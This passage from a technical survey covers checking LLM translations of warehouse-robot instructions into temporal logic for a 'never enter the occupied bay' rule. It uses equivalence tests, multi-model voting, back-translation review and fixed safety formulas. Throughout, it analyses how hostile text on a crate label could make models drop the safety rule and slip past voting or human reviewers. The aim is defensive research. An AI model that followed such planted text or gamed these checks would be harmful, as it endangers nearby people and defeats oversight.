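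Implication can be proved for a restricted form of STL. *STLSat* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that decides whether a formula is satisfiable and can produce a witness signal. If the tool finds that "new and not old" is unsatisfiable, the new formula implies the old one. The tool requires every time window to have an end, treats time as discrete steps, and allows only linear conditions on the signals. The distance rule meets these requirements if δ is itself a signal, but not if the formula has to compute the distance from the robot's and the person's coordinates.

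The satisfiability problem for this form of STL is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the formula's length, partly because a time window written with a few digits can cover thousands of steps. *STLSat* runs three solving methods at once and uses whichever finishes first. On nine of ten sets of engineering requirements, the fastest method took less than 0.04 seconds, while the tenth set took 37.6 seconds. On two sets of 2,000 random formulas, at least one method solved 1,429 formulas in the first set and 1,272 in the second. The distance rule is much simpler than most of these formulas, so comparing two versions of it should be quick.

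The checker can also be wrong. Zamponi and colleagues found a flaw in an earlier tool that two of them helped develop. To run faster, that tool skipped some time steps, so it could miss conflicts at those steps and give incorrect answers. In an implication test, mistaking an unsatisfiable formula for a satisfiable one would cause a false alarm, while the opposite mistake would let a weakened safety rule through. The team proved their new method correct by hand and then checked the proofs with a proof assistant.

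### Where the trusted formula comes from

Tagliaferro and colleagues wrote the reference formulas for their benchmark by hand. Bayat and colleagues started from formulas, so they had a reference for every sentence. A new warehouse instruction has no reference formula, and if a trusted one existed, the robot could use it directly.

A second program can't compute the reference from the operator's words alone, because they may not contain everything the operator intends. Ye and Yin point out that people often leave out thresholds, time limits and the conditions that trigger a rule. "Keep well away from people" doesn't specify whether 1.0 m is far enough. Bayat and colleagues' system therefore asks the user to confirm a plain-language version of the formula for a new instruction before computing a controller.

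A deployed robot can still use equivalence checks in a few situations. If the same crate job comes up every morning, the system can compare each new translation with the one the operator first approved. An implication test can also show whether a repair loop has weakened a formula. Comparing translations from several models doesn't require a reference formula either, but the models can agree on a wrong translation.

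### Testing only the safety rule

A narrower test needs a trusted formula only for the bay rule, which stays the same from job to job, so the warehouse can run it even if it doesn't have a trusted formula for every delivery. The program checks only whether the translator's formula implies the bay rule, `G(p → ¬b)`.

The narrower test can't check the rest of the instruction:

| Translator's formula | Compared with the full crate formula | Does it imply the bay rule? |
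|---|---|---|
| `F(d ∧ c)` | Weaker | No |
| `F d ∧ G(p → ¬b)` | Weaker | Yes |
| `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(p → ¬b) ∧ F e` | Stronger | Yes |

The second formula allows the robot to leave gate 1 open, and the third sends crate 2 to the exit. Both pass the narrower test because neither allows the robot to be in an occupied bay.

An ordinary task formula, however, almost always fails the check. If the operator says only "Take crate 1 to dock B and leave gate 1 closed," the correct translation is `F(d ∧ c)`, which doesn't imply the bay rule because it doesn't mention people or the bay. The failure doesn't mean that the translator made a mistake or was attacked.

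The simplest remedy is to attach the rule, giving `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(p → ¬b)`. Any formula with the rule attached passes the implication test, so the test no longer checks the translation. If trusted software attaches the rule after translation, the test checks only that this software worked.

Li and colleagues require the translator's formulas themselves to pass the narrower test. In their AutoSafeLTL framework, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters translates a driving task into LTL. The framework checks the formula's syntax and matches its propositions with those in the safety rules. RABIT then tests language inclusion, meaning that every sequence the task formula permits must also satisfy the safety rule. If the test fails, the framework extracts a counterexample, GPT-4 explains the problem, and the smaller model rewrites the formula.

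They tested the framework on 300 navigation tasks:

| Translator | First formulas that failed | Failed after repair | Average rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 0% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% | 7.8 |
| nl2spec | 100% | 0% | 6.5 |
| AutoSafeLTL's fine-tuned model | 98% | 0% | 4.3 |

The paper's text gives 5.7 rounds for the fine-tuned model, not the 4.3 in its tables.

The first formulas had high failure rates even though GPT-4 translated 92.3% of the tasks correctly and the fine-tuned model 93.6%. Most of the failing formulas were therefore accurate translations that, like `F(d ∧ c)`, presumably left out the safety rules. The failure rate after repair is 0% by design, because the framework outputs only formulas that pass. It gives up after a maximum number of rounds or a time limit, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

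Repair loops that stop when a planner succeeds tend to delete conditions. A loop that stops when the formula implies a safety rule can't succeed by deletion alone, because deleting conditions makes the formula imply less. It tends to add restrictions, and it could accept a self-contradictory formula, since that implies every rule. The paper doesn't describe a separate satisfiability check, which would reject such a formula.

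Repair can also change the task. Li and colleagues prioritize safety over exact fidelity to the instruction, and their framework may choose a different route to the same destination. On 1,000 tasks, the translations preserved the main objectives 94.7% of the time after the first stage of fine-tuning and 91.1% after the last. These figures seem to describe the models' translations before repair. None of the tests included hostile text. The model reads a description of the surroundings while making repairs, so text planted in that description might change the task and still pass the safety test.

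In the paper's worked example, the final formula supposedly passed the check but, as printed, doesn't imply one of the safety rules. The rule says that whenever the car has driven straight for 1 km, it has arrived at its destination. The formula doesn't contain either proposition under the name the rule uses, and it permits a sequence in which the first is true and the second false. It also contains a clause of the form `F x ∨ G ¬x`, which is always true. The example may contain a printing error, but it leaves some doubt about what the framework accepted.

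### When matching formulas are still wrong

Spot treats each proposition as a bare name, so it can't detect a poisoned map entry that links "charging bay" to the storeroom. It can catch a wrong name in the formula itself, but only after grounding, because a rule about the storeroom and a rule about the bay look the same when both use placeholders. *GinSign* therefore scores formulas after linking each placeholder to a predicate and objects from the system's list, and reports that 95.5% are equivalent to the reference.

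Different names for the same thing cause the opposite problem. If the translator writes `robot_in_bay` and the reference has `at_bay`, Spot treats them as unrelated and reports a difference that doesn't exist. AutoSafeLTL uses GPT-4 to replace unfamiliar names with the closest match. Without this step, repair took an average of 15.0 rounds instead of 4.3. But in a warehouse, such a step might replace "dock C" with "dock B". The robot would then take the crate to the wrong dock, and the safety test would still pass. Requiring the translator to choose from a fixed list of names would avoid this guesswork.

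Equivalence checking can miss a hazard that the fixed list of propositions leaves out. If the list has no proposition for a forklift in the bay, neither the translator's formula nor the reference can refer to one, so the two can be equivalent even though both allow the robot to drive into the bay while a forklift is there. If the list includes the proposition and only the translator omits it, the check will detect the difference, provided that the reference uses it.

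The reference can also contain the same error as the translation. If a second language model writes the reference after reading the same crate label, both formulas may lack the bay rule, and Spot will correctly report that they are equivalent. The reference has to come from someone who didn't rely on the label, or have been written before the label appeared.

The comparison can also report violations that can't happen in the warehouse. The witness for the deleted clause puts the robot in the bay at the first moment, although it starts at dock A. That alarm is still justified, because the robot could drive into the bay a moment later. But if the translator writes `G ¬m`, meaning that the robot never moves, the formula fails the implication test even though a robot that stays at dock A can't break the bay rule. The formulas don't encode the connection between m and b, so Spot returns a witness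 in which a motionless robot is in the bay.

Adding a model of the warehouse to the product removes such false alarms, because the program then checks only sequences the model allows. Bayat and colleagues already combine a formula's automaton with a finite model of the robot's world when they compute a controller. But a wrong model can hide a real weakening. If the model excludes every sequence in which someone enters the bay, `F(d ∧ c)` becomes equivalent to the full crate formula, and the comparison does not detect the missing safety rule. It is therefore safer to run the comparison without the model first, then use the model to prioritize the alarms.

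## Does comparing several models' translations help?

A warehouse with no trusted formula can still have several models translate the same instruction and check whether they agree:

1. Each model translates the instruction without seeing the others' answers.
2. A program such as Spot groups the formulas that are logically equivalent.
3. If the largest group is big enough, the system accepts its formula.
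4. Otherwise, the robot waits while the system asks a person.

Suppose one model translates the crate instruction as `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(p → ¬b)`, another as `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G ¬(p ∧ b)`, and a third as `F(d ∧ c)`, which lacks the bay rule. The first two formulas are equivalent, so a system that requires a majority accepts them and keeps the rule. A system that requires unanimity asks the operator. But if a hostile crate label leads two of the models to drop the rule, the majority system accepts the wrong formula. The value of voting therefore depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

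### Agreeing on names

The models must use the same atomic propositions for Spot to compare their formulas. The simplest solution is a fixed list of names. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the models naming rules, under which `p_box_1` means that the robot picks up box 1, and discards any answer that breaks them. A program then merges names with similar meanings, unless their numbers differ. It could treat `box_1` and `package_1` as the same object, but not `box_1` and `package_2`.

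Sundarsingh and colleagues warn that merging too readily can combine different things. "Charging bay" and "loading bay" are similar phrases with no numbers to distinguish them, so merging them could hide a disagreement about which room the bay rule covers.

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues) replaces names with placeholders during translation and restores the names afterwards. All the formulas then share the same placeholders, but a mistake in the replacement step would affect them all.

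### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a hostile label fools each of three models with probability 0.2, and every model it fools writes the same wrong formula. If the models fail independently, the label fools at least two of them with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

and all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Requiring a majority roughly halves the risk compared with using one model, and requiring unanimity divides it by 25. But if the models always fail together, both probabilities are 0.2, and three models are no safer than one.

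Hostile text in a shared input makes the models more likely to fail together, partly because some wordings work better than others. Suppose half of an attacker's labels fool each model 40% of the time, independently of the other models, and the other half never work. Each model then fails 20% of the time on average. But if one model fails, the label must be one that works, so each of the other models has a 40% chance of failing too.

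| How the failures are related | At least two models fooled | All three fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.104 | 0.008 |
| Half the labels work 40% of the time, the rest never | 0.176 | 0.032 |
| Always together | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An attacker who tests the labels first can discard the useless ones, which raises the values in the middle row to 0.352 and 0.064. Real wordings can differ even more in their effect, as the all-or-nothing results for two of Dorzhiev's models showed.

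Software engineers encountered the same problem with programs written by people. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different programmers had written from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Those shared failures were accidental, but an attacker would search for inputs that cause them.

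### Several samples from one model

Wu and colleagues' system takes its votes from a single translator. A language model explains and paraphrases the user's command in 20 ways. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model then generates ten LTL formulas for each paraphrase, 200 in total. Spot groups the equivalent formulas, and the system takes its formula from the largest group, however small that group is.

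Voting improved accuracy on all four test sets. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of errors that it removed.

| Test set | Correct without voting | Correct with voting | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSM | 92.7% | 96.6% | 53% |
| Cleanup World | 91.0% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% | 83% |
| Tabletop manipulation | 87.4% | 95.2% | 62% |

Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting can give high confidence when a model is more than 50% accurate. This holds if the model is equally accurate on every instruction and its samples err independently. In that case, the majority of 200 samples at 88.4% accuracy would almost never be wrong. Some errors remained after voting, which suggests that some instructions lead the model to the same mistake most of the time, although a few of the reference formulas may also be questionable.

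Voting can defeat a weak attack by hostile text but make a strong one more reliable. If the text removes the bay rule from 40% of the samples and the rest are correct, the correct formula will almost certainly win a vote among 200 samples, but if it removes the rule from 60%, the wrong formula will almost certainly win.

The paraphrasing step is another weak point, because the translator reads the paraphrases instead of the original command. If hostile text makes the first model omit the bay rule from every paraphrase, all 200 formulas will probably lack it. Paraphrasing might also remove the hostile text, but Wu and colleagues report results only for ordinary commands.

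*SCP-NL2TL* shows that a model's repeated translations can be equivalent and still be wrong. GPT-5.2, with 20 examples in its prompt, translated each STL instruction five times, and just under half of its translations were wrong. The translation was wrong for 37.5% of the instructions whose five formulas were all equivalent, and for 77.8% of the rest. A system that accepted a translation only when all five formulas were equivalent would have accepted a wrong formula for about 27% of all instructions.

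The benchmark caused part of the problem, because 114 of its instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas. Agreement also indicated correctness much more reliably for a fine-tuned translator into a different logic that describes spatial relations. Accepting only its unanimous answers would have meant accepting wrong formulas for about 5% of instructions.

Voting on individual symbols could be riskier than voting on whole formulas. *CoT-TL* scores each proposition and operator by how often it appears across several outputs, then uses those scores to rate each formula. Suppose three of five outputs contain the full crate formula and two contain only `F(d ∧ c)`, which omits the bay rule. The symbols in the short formula appear in all five outputs, while those found only in the bay rule appear in three. If a formula's rating is the average score of its distinct symbols, the short formula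 gets 1.0 and the full one about 0.78. The short formula would be rated higher even though most outputs included the bay rule.

### Agreement between different models

Sundarsingh and colleagues use two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, but consult the second only when the first produces more than one frequent answer. The system builds an LTL formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it asks GPT-4o for the next symbol ten times and keeps the answers that appear often enough. If only one answer remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it puts the same question to DeepSeek and keeps the answers that both models support. If there is still more than one, the user chooses among them or, if none is correct, can stop the translation.

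The system sets the frequency cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to achieve a chosen success rate. Each test used 200 scenarios for this purpose and 20 others to measure success. With a target of 99%, the results were:

| Set-up | Correct formulas | Formulas that needed the user's help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the user | 98.2% | 36.5% |
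| GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3 and the user | 99.24% | 4% |

The second model mainly reduced the number of questions the user had to answer. It offers little protection when hostile text makes the first model confidently wrong. For example, after writing `F(d ∧ c)`, GPT-4o can either continue with the bay rule or end the formula. If a crate label leads it to end the formula all ten times, the system accepts the result without consulting DeepSeek or the user.

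The statistical guarantee doesn't cover this case either. It assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and that the user answers correctly. An instruction with hostile text attached breaks the first assumption unless the calibration examples contained similar attacks at a similar rate.

In *NoTB*, Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) consulted every model on every task, though the models wrote hardware designs instead of translating robot instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 Coder each wrote five designs per task. A formal checker grouped the designs that behave identically on all inputs, and the researchers counted how many of the four models had a design in the largest group. They then tested whether that group was correct. In the table, precision is the share of accepted tasks that were correct, and coverage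 is the share of all 70 evaluated tasks that the system accepted.

| Models required in the largest group | Accepted | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 | 95% | 27% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 | 87% | 33% |
| At least two | 34 | 29 | 85% | 49% |
| No minimum | 70 | 44 | 63% | 100% |

Agreement between models was therefore informative, but requiring all four to agree meant setting aside 26 tasks in which the largest group of agreeing models was correct. The precision figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 75% to 99%. In one task, all four models agreed on a wrong design. Models that failed independently would rarely produce the same wrong behaviour, so this case suggests a shared cause, such as an unclear specification.

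The formal comparison also mattered. When Alvanaki and colleagues instead grouped the same designs by their behaviour on tests written by a language model, four-model precision ranged from 43% to 84%, depending on which model wrote the tests. A translator that compared formulas on a few example journeys might similarly miss a weakened bay rule.

Agreement on ordinary inputs is not evidence that the models resist attack. The 95% precision reflects mistakes models make when nobody is trying to mislead them. A hostile label gives all the models the same reason to make the same mistake. To measure resistance, researchers would have to give every model the same hostile text and count how often they agree on a formula that omits the bay rule.

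### Giving the models different inputs

Keeping outside text away from at least one model can restore some independence. In the warehouse, the first translator could read only the operator's message and the approved list of names, while the second could also read crate labels and camera transcripts, so a hostile label could influence only the second. If the first formula contains the bay rule and the second doesn't, the outside text is a likely cause.

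This requires unanimity, or at least a veto for the translator with the restricted input, because two models that read the label could outvote a third that doesn't. The separation also fails if the operator has pasted hostile text into the message or if all the models use the same poisoned examples.

Useful information can also cause disagreements. A genuine "no entry" notice might lead the second translator to add a rule, and the first may be unable to tell which crate has a red label. Such cases would go to a person.

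*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose language-model components receive different inputs. The component that writes safety rules for a scene receives general principles, a description of the scene and a list of the robot's skills, but not the user's instruction. The component that judges a plan doesn't receive the planner's explanation of why the plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict.

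The separation is incomplete, because a later step reads the instruction to decide which rules are relevant, and hostile text could cause it to omit one. The attack success rate was 0% on two sets of hostile instructions, but this result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much separating the inputs contributed.

### Delay, ambiguity and blocked jobs

Using several models takes more time and computation. If the models run in parallel, the delay depends on the slowest one, and comparing short LTL formulas adds little. Repeated sampling can require more computation. Sundarsingh and colleagues' method would need about 150 calls to the first model for the crate formula, because each of its 14 symbols and the end marker requires ten answers. For hardware designs, which are harder to compare, the median time per task was 16 minutes with five designs from each model and one minute with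 one design from each. Using one design kept precision with four models above 93% but reduced coverage from 27% to 14%.

Some disagreements arise because the instruction is ambiguous. In one test instruction from Sundarsingh and colleagues, a robot must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" an item. This could mean the delivery may begin at any time, or only after the robot reaches street 4. They chose the first reading and counted the second as an error, but two good models could easily produce different translations. The words "never enter" in the bay rule are similarly ambiguous. Approved wording for common rules would prevent some of this ambiguity.

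An attacker can also stop the robot by making the models disagree. With three independent models, each fooled with probability 0.2, a system that requires unanimity would ask a person 48% of the time. If the models always failed together, they would never disagree. Independence therefore helps protect against a wrong formula but also makes it easier for an attacker to delay a delivery.

If the system requires only a majority, a single fooled model can't stop the job, but two fooled models can remove the bay rule. The system could instead decide the delivery by majority and ask a person whenever any translation contains a safety clause that the winning formula doesn't imply. A hostile label would then have to fool all three models to remove the bay rule unnoticed, though it could still delay the delivery by making one of them add a false safety clause.

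## Can a person catch the change from a plain-language back-translation?

When the models disagree about the bay rule, the system asks the warehouse operator, who probably can't read `F(d ∧ c)`. Back-translation turns the formal specification into plain language that the operator can judge. The operator should notice a crate going to the wrong dock, but is much less likely to notice a missing rule, because an accurate back-translation describes only what the formula contains.

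### Three descriptions of the shortened formula

Suppose the translator has dropped the bay rule from the crate formula and written only `F(d ∧ c)`. The system could present this to the operator in several forms:

| Form of review | Source | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentence | A program replaces each operator with a fixed phrase | "At some moment, crate 1 is at dock B and gate 1 is closed." |
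| Free summary | A language model describes the formula | "The robot will deliver crate 1 to dock B, with gate 1 closed." |
| Example runs | A program generates sequences that the formula accepts or rejects | Accepted: the crate is at dock B while gate 1 is closed. Rejected: gate 1 stays open for ever. |

All of these descriptions are accurate, and none mentions the charging bay.

The template program translates a formula from the inside outwards. For the missing clause, `G(p → ¬b)`, it would first write "if a person is in the bay, the robot is not in the bay" and then put "at every moment" in front. The same formula always gives the same sentence, and the program never reads the crate label, so hostile text can't change the wording directly. But the fixed phrases can be ambiguous. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot's motor that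 is on "until" the robot reaches its destination. Most readers would expect the motor to stop there, but `x U y` allows x to stay true after y becomes true.

A free summary is easier to read, but the model may leave out a time limit or blur two conditions together.

Example runs can also fail to reveal the missing rule, because a program such as Spot builds the automaton for `F(d ∧ c)` from only the propositions in that formula. Since p and b don't appear in it, runs taken from the automaton contain no information about people or the bay. To show the operator a robot driving through an occupied bay, the system has to add those two propositions itself.

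### Making the missing rule visible

A checklist can show the operator that a rule is missing. A program tests whether the formula implies each required clause and prints the result beside the description, for example "Keeps the robot out of the charging bay while a person is there: no." Someone trustworthy has to write the checklist, and it can cover only rules known in advance.

For repeated jobs, the system can also show the operator what has changed since the last approved version, which would expose a missing gate condition or bay rule.

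Another option is to link each phrase of the instruction to the part of the formula that expresses it. The nl2spec tool by Cosler and colleagues prompts the model to produce these links along with the formula. The user can add, edit or delete a link, and the model then translates again with the corrected links in its prompt. The tool also queries the model several times and displays alternative links with a confidence score based on how often each appeared.

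For the crate instruction, "take crate 1 to dock B" would link to `d` and "leave gate 1 closed" to `c`. The sentence about the charging bay would have no link, which would warn the reviewer if they noticed it. The model's list can omit parts of the instruction, so a program should highlight every phrase without a link.

A formula can be wrong even when all its links are correct. In the nl2spec prompt that contains the bracket error, the links pair "every" with `G`, "eventually" with `F` and "followed by" with the arrow. Each pair is reasonable, but none shows how much of the formula `G` covers.

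The model also writes the links and the formula in one output, so hostile text could affect both. The model might link the bay sentence to a clause that the final formula doesn't contain. A program could catch that by checking that every linked part occurs in the formula, but this check would not catch a model that links the bay sentence to `c`.

Cosler and colleagues' user study did not test whether reviewers find such errors. Five experts wrote 36 difficult sentences, and the tool's first translation was correct for 44.4% of them. In a separate experiment without human help, the researchers gave one model's links to a weaker model, which then correctly translated four of 11 sentences it had previously got wrong, so the links are useful at least to another model.

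Newcomb and Ochoa also had their models explain which phrase led to which part of each formula, and consulted these explanations when it was unclear what a formula was meant to express. They suggest adding a timeline drawing for people who don't know LTL. A timeline of `F(d ∧ c)` would have the same gap as the template sentence.

### How the description itself can go wrong

A summary can be more reassuring than the formula it describes. The risk depends largely on what the summarising model reads:

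| Summariser's input | Possible summary of `F(d ∧ c)` |
|---|---|
| The formula and approved descriptions of its propositions | "Deliver crate 1 to dock B, with gate 1 closed." |
| The formula and the operator's instruction | "Deliver crate 1 to dock B, with gate 1 closed, keeping out of the bay while a person is there." |
| The formula, the instruction and the hostile crate label | The same reassuring sentence, or whatever the label leads the model to write |

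In the second row, the summariser fills a gap in the formula with meaning inferred from the instruction, even though the summariser itself has not been attacked. The operator then sees a faithful version of the original request and approves a formula that lacks the bay rule.

A summariser that reads only the formula can't copy the missing rule from the instruction, though it could still guess that a warehouse robot avoids people. It also has less context for interpreting unclear names. No published study appears to have compared this design, on altered formulas, with one that also reads the instruction, but using only the formula seems safer. The operator can then compare the summary with the original instruction.

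Having another language model make that comparison would bring back some of the weaknesses of a model critic. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested models on seven patterns of temporal constraint, written informally, precisely, or precisely with the LTL formula added. No format reliably improved accuracy across the models and patterns.

Summaries and templates can both repeat misleading names. If a poisoned map entry links "charging bay" to the storeroom, the description will still refer to the charging bay. A translator that can invent names might write `F delivered_safely`, where the proposition only means that the crate is at dock B. The back-translation "The crate is delivered safely" sounds like a safety rule, but the formula contains none. An invented name could also carry text from the crate label into the summariser's prompt.

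Placeholders would prevent much of this. The summariser would describe a formula about `prop_1` and `prop_2`, and a program would then insert approved descriptions, including a map location for each place. A second program could translate the finished summary back into LTL and compare the result with the original formula. The invented promise to keep out of the bay should appear as a difference, though errors in this translation would cause false alarms.

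### How accurately people read specifications

People seem to read LTL better than they write it, but they still make many mistakes when reading it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to put short formulas into English. Two groups of students, with 57 and 11 people, were wrong 23% and 24% of the time, and a group of 29 researchers who already knew some LTL was wrong 15% of the time. When the same groups wrote formulas from English sentences, their error rates were 47%, 47% and 28%.

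When readers misjudged whether a formula contained "always" or "eventually", they more often added an absent operator than overlooked a present one. Adding one would help an attacker. If the translator drops the `G` from the bay rule, the remaining formula, `p → ¬b`, applies only at the first moment, but a reader may assume "always" and approve it. A template should therefore print "at the first moment only" for such a formula.

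In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues also compared describing a formula with judging whether it accepts a given sequence. Some groups worked with a version of LTL for finite sequences.

| Group | Wrong descriptions | Wrong judgements of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had studied LTL, 2023 | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Students who had studied LTL, 2024 | 16.0% | 2.8% |
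| Researchers linked to a temporal-logic symposium | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 48.4% | 27.2% |
| The same class, after the lecture | 39.2% | 19.9% |

Judging a sequence was easier for every group than giving a description, which favours example runs. But the gap in scores exaggerates the difference in understanding, because a guess would be right half the time on the two-answer sequence questions and almost never when giving a description.

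*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found no significant difference in accuracy between people's judgments of specifications shown as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, although participants preferred the text. In the experiment, 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. On average, they answered 45% correctly, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

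Participants also tended to approve specifications. When a specification allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Such a specification resembles the crate formula without its bay rule, which permits both good and dangerous journeys. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

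Making people work through examples didn't solve the problem. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 adults played a similar game in which they judged specifications valid or invalid. Some had to draw three winning runs before calling a specification valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid. Some of these participants also received automatic feedback on whether each run satisfied the specification.

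| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No runs required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Runs required, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Runs required, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and these figures exclude eight people who gave up. Without feedback, 34% of the runs that participants drew broke the specification.

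Even correct runs could mislead people. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that satisfied it. A warehouse operator could make the same mistake by drawing three deliveries through the corridor and approving `F(d ∧ c)`. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine a robot that was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues recommend that software look for such edge cases and show them to the reviewer.

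These percentages don't predict how well a warehouse operator would do. The participants had to work out every consequence of an unfamiliar specification on a map, which is harder than checking a short list of familiar rules. The experiments also contained many faulty specifications, whereas an operator might see very few.

None of these studies tested reviewers against deliberate changes. The faulty specifications were ordinary test items, and nobody appears to have removed a clause from an approved specification and counted how many reviewers noticed. A direct test would use the same altered formulas for every group of reviewers and give each group one format, such as a template sentence, a free summary, a checklist or a set of example runs. It would also need enough unaltered formulas to measure how often each group raised a false alarm.

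### Choosing examples that reveal the difference

Example runs are more useful when a program chooses them to separate competing formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that does this. It works as follows:

1. One or more language models write several candidate formulas.
2. A program merges equivalent candidates and finds sequences on which the remaining ones differ.
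3. The user accepts or rejects each sequence, or marks it as unsure.
4. The tool discards a candidate after two votes against it, and selects one only if it has at least one vote in its favour.

If the candidates are the full crate formula and the shortened `F(d ∧ c)`, the program can show a run in which the robot enters the occupied bay and later delivers the crate. The operator can reject this run as dangerous without noticing that a clause is missing from the formula. Rejecting two such runs would eliminate the shortened formula.

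This works only if at least one candidate still contains the bay rule. PICK can also create candidates by altering a formula to reflect known misunderstandings. A warehouse could similarly add a version with each standing safety rule restored.

In user studies, PICK significantly improved accuracy for text-matching patterns and access-control policies. For LTL, beginners using PICK did as well as participants with relevant training. Beginners classified a median of eight sequences with three candidates, ten with seven and 13 with nine. The wrong LTL candidates came from answers that people had given in earlier studies, so the LTL study tested honest mistakes.

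Users misjudge examples too. In early trials with text patterns by Prasad and colleagues, a single vote discarded a candidate, and many participants eliminated every option. The researchers then raised the threshold to two votes. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) also describe labelled examples as often error-prone, and propose letting users choose among a few high-level behaviours instead.

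Examples can also help experts. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which produces example signals for a formula so that the person writing it can check whether it means what they intended. The paper's authors, who have backgrounds in logic, report that they found it useful while writing driving scenarios, but they did not run a controlled comparison.

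*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a complete planning system for farm robots that uses sample runs to check a formula. One language model writes a mission plan, and another writes an LTL formula for the same request. Spot generates runs that the formula accepts, and a reviewer compares them with the original mission text. If the reviewer rejects the runs, the second model rewrites the formula. Once the reviewer approves them, another program checks the plan against the formula.

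The reviewer can be a person, but in the experiments it was GPT-5. The system attempted 14 missions five times each and succeeded in 63 of the 70 attempts. In one case, the reviewer caught a misreading of a request for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". These results don't show how well a farmer would review the runs. Hostile wording in the mission text could also mislead GPT-5, just as it could mislead the PDDL critic.

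The planner's version of LTL also leaves out `G`, so it can't express the bay rule. Its sample runs show the robot completing tasks, but a few acceptable runs can't establish that something never happens. One farmer asked for 300 feet of planting in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. A mission with that distance passed in all five attempts, apparently because the checks covered the order of actions but not the edge of the field.

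### Which changes need a person?

A reviewer who has to approve every translation will probably start approving them automatically. Prasad and colleagues point to the same habit with security and medical alerts, and argue that each question should be meaningful and rare. If a warehouse ran 200 jobs a day and each required eight ten-second classifications, the review would take almost four and a half hours a day. An attacker could add to this work with labels that cause harmless disagreements, then wait for the reviewer to stop reading carefully.

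Programs can settle many cases before they reach a person:

| What the program finds | Suggested review |
|---|---|
| The formula is equivalent to an approved one, and its names refer to the same things | None |
| The delivery is new, and every required clause still holds | The operator reads one template sentence |
| A name is new or refers to a new location | Somebody checks the location on the map |
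| A safety clause is missing or weaker | A second person sees the clause and a dangerous run that the change would allow |

The wording of the question matters too, because "Is this specification correct?" invites the approval that Siu and colleagues observed. They recommend showing several specifications and asking which is valid. For the bay rule, the system could ask whether the robot may enter while a person is inside, and accept only an explicit answer. It could also occasionally show reviewers a formula with a known fault, without sending it to the robot, to measure how many faults they catch.

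## Can safety rules be kept out of the translation step?

The bay rule is the same for every job, so the warehouse has no reason to translate it again each time the robot receives an order. Somebody who knows LTL can write `G(p → ¬b)` once, a colleague can check it, and the warehouse can store it where neither the translator nor the operator can change it. At run time, the translator writes only a task formula, and a short program gives the solver

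`task ∧ safety`

For the crate job, this produces the same formula as before, `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(p → ¬b)`, but now only the first half, `F(d ∧ c)`, depends on a language model and any crate labels it has read.

### Why a bad translation can't remove the rule

Let T be the task formula and S the safety formula. Any sequence of states that satisfies T ∧ S also satisfies S, whatever T contains, even if an attacker wrote T. Given T ∧ S, a controller synthesiser either finds a controller that obeys S or finds none, in which case the robot has nothing to execute.

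Unlike the repair loop of Li and colleagues, this design leaves the task formula alone.

The table combines the bay rule with several altered task formulas. As before, e means crate 2 is at the exit, n means it is night, and m means the robot is moving.

| Translator's task formula | Effect after joining the bay rule |
|---|---|
| `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G((p ∧ n) → ¬b)` | The weakened copy of the rule adds nothing, and the robot behaves correctly |
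| `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(p → b)` | The robot doesn't start |
| `F d` | The robot may leave gate 1 open |
| `F(d ∧ c) ∧ F e` | The robot also takes crate 2 to the exit |
| `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G ¬m` | The robot doesn't start |

The real rule and the reversed one, `G(p → b)`, can both hold only if nobody ever enters the bay. The robot can't guarantee that, so the synthesiser finds no controller. The attack then delays a delivery, when it could otherwise have injured somebody.

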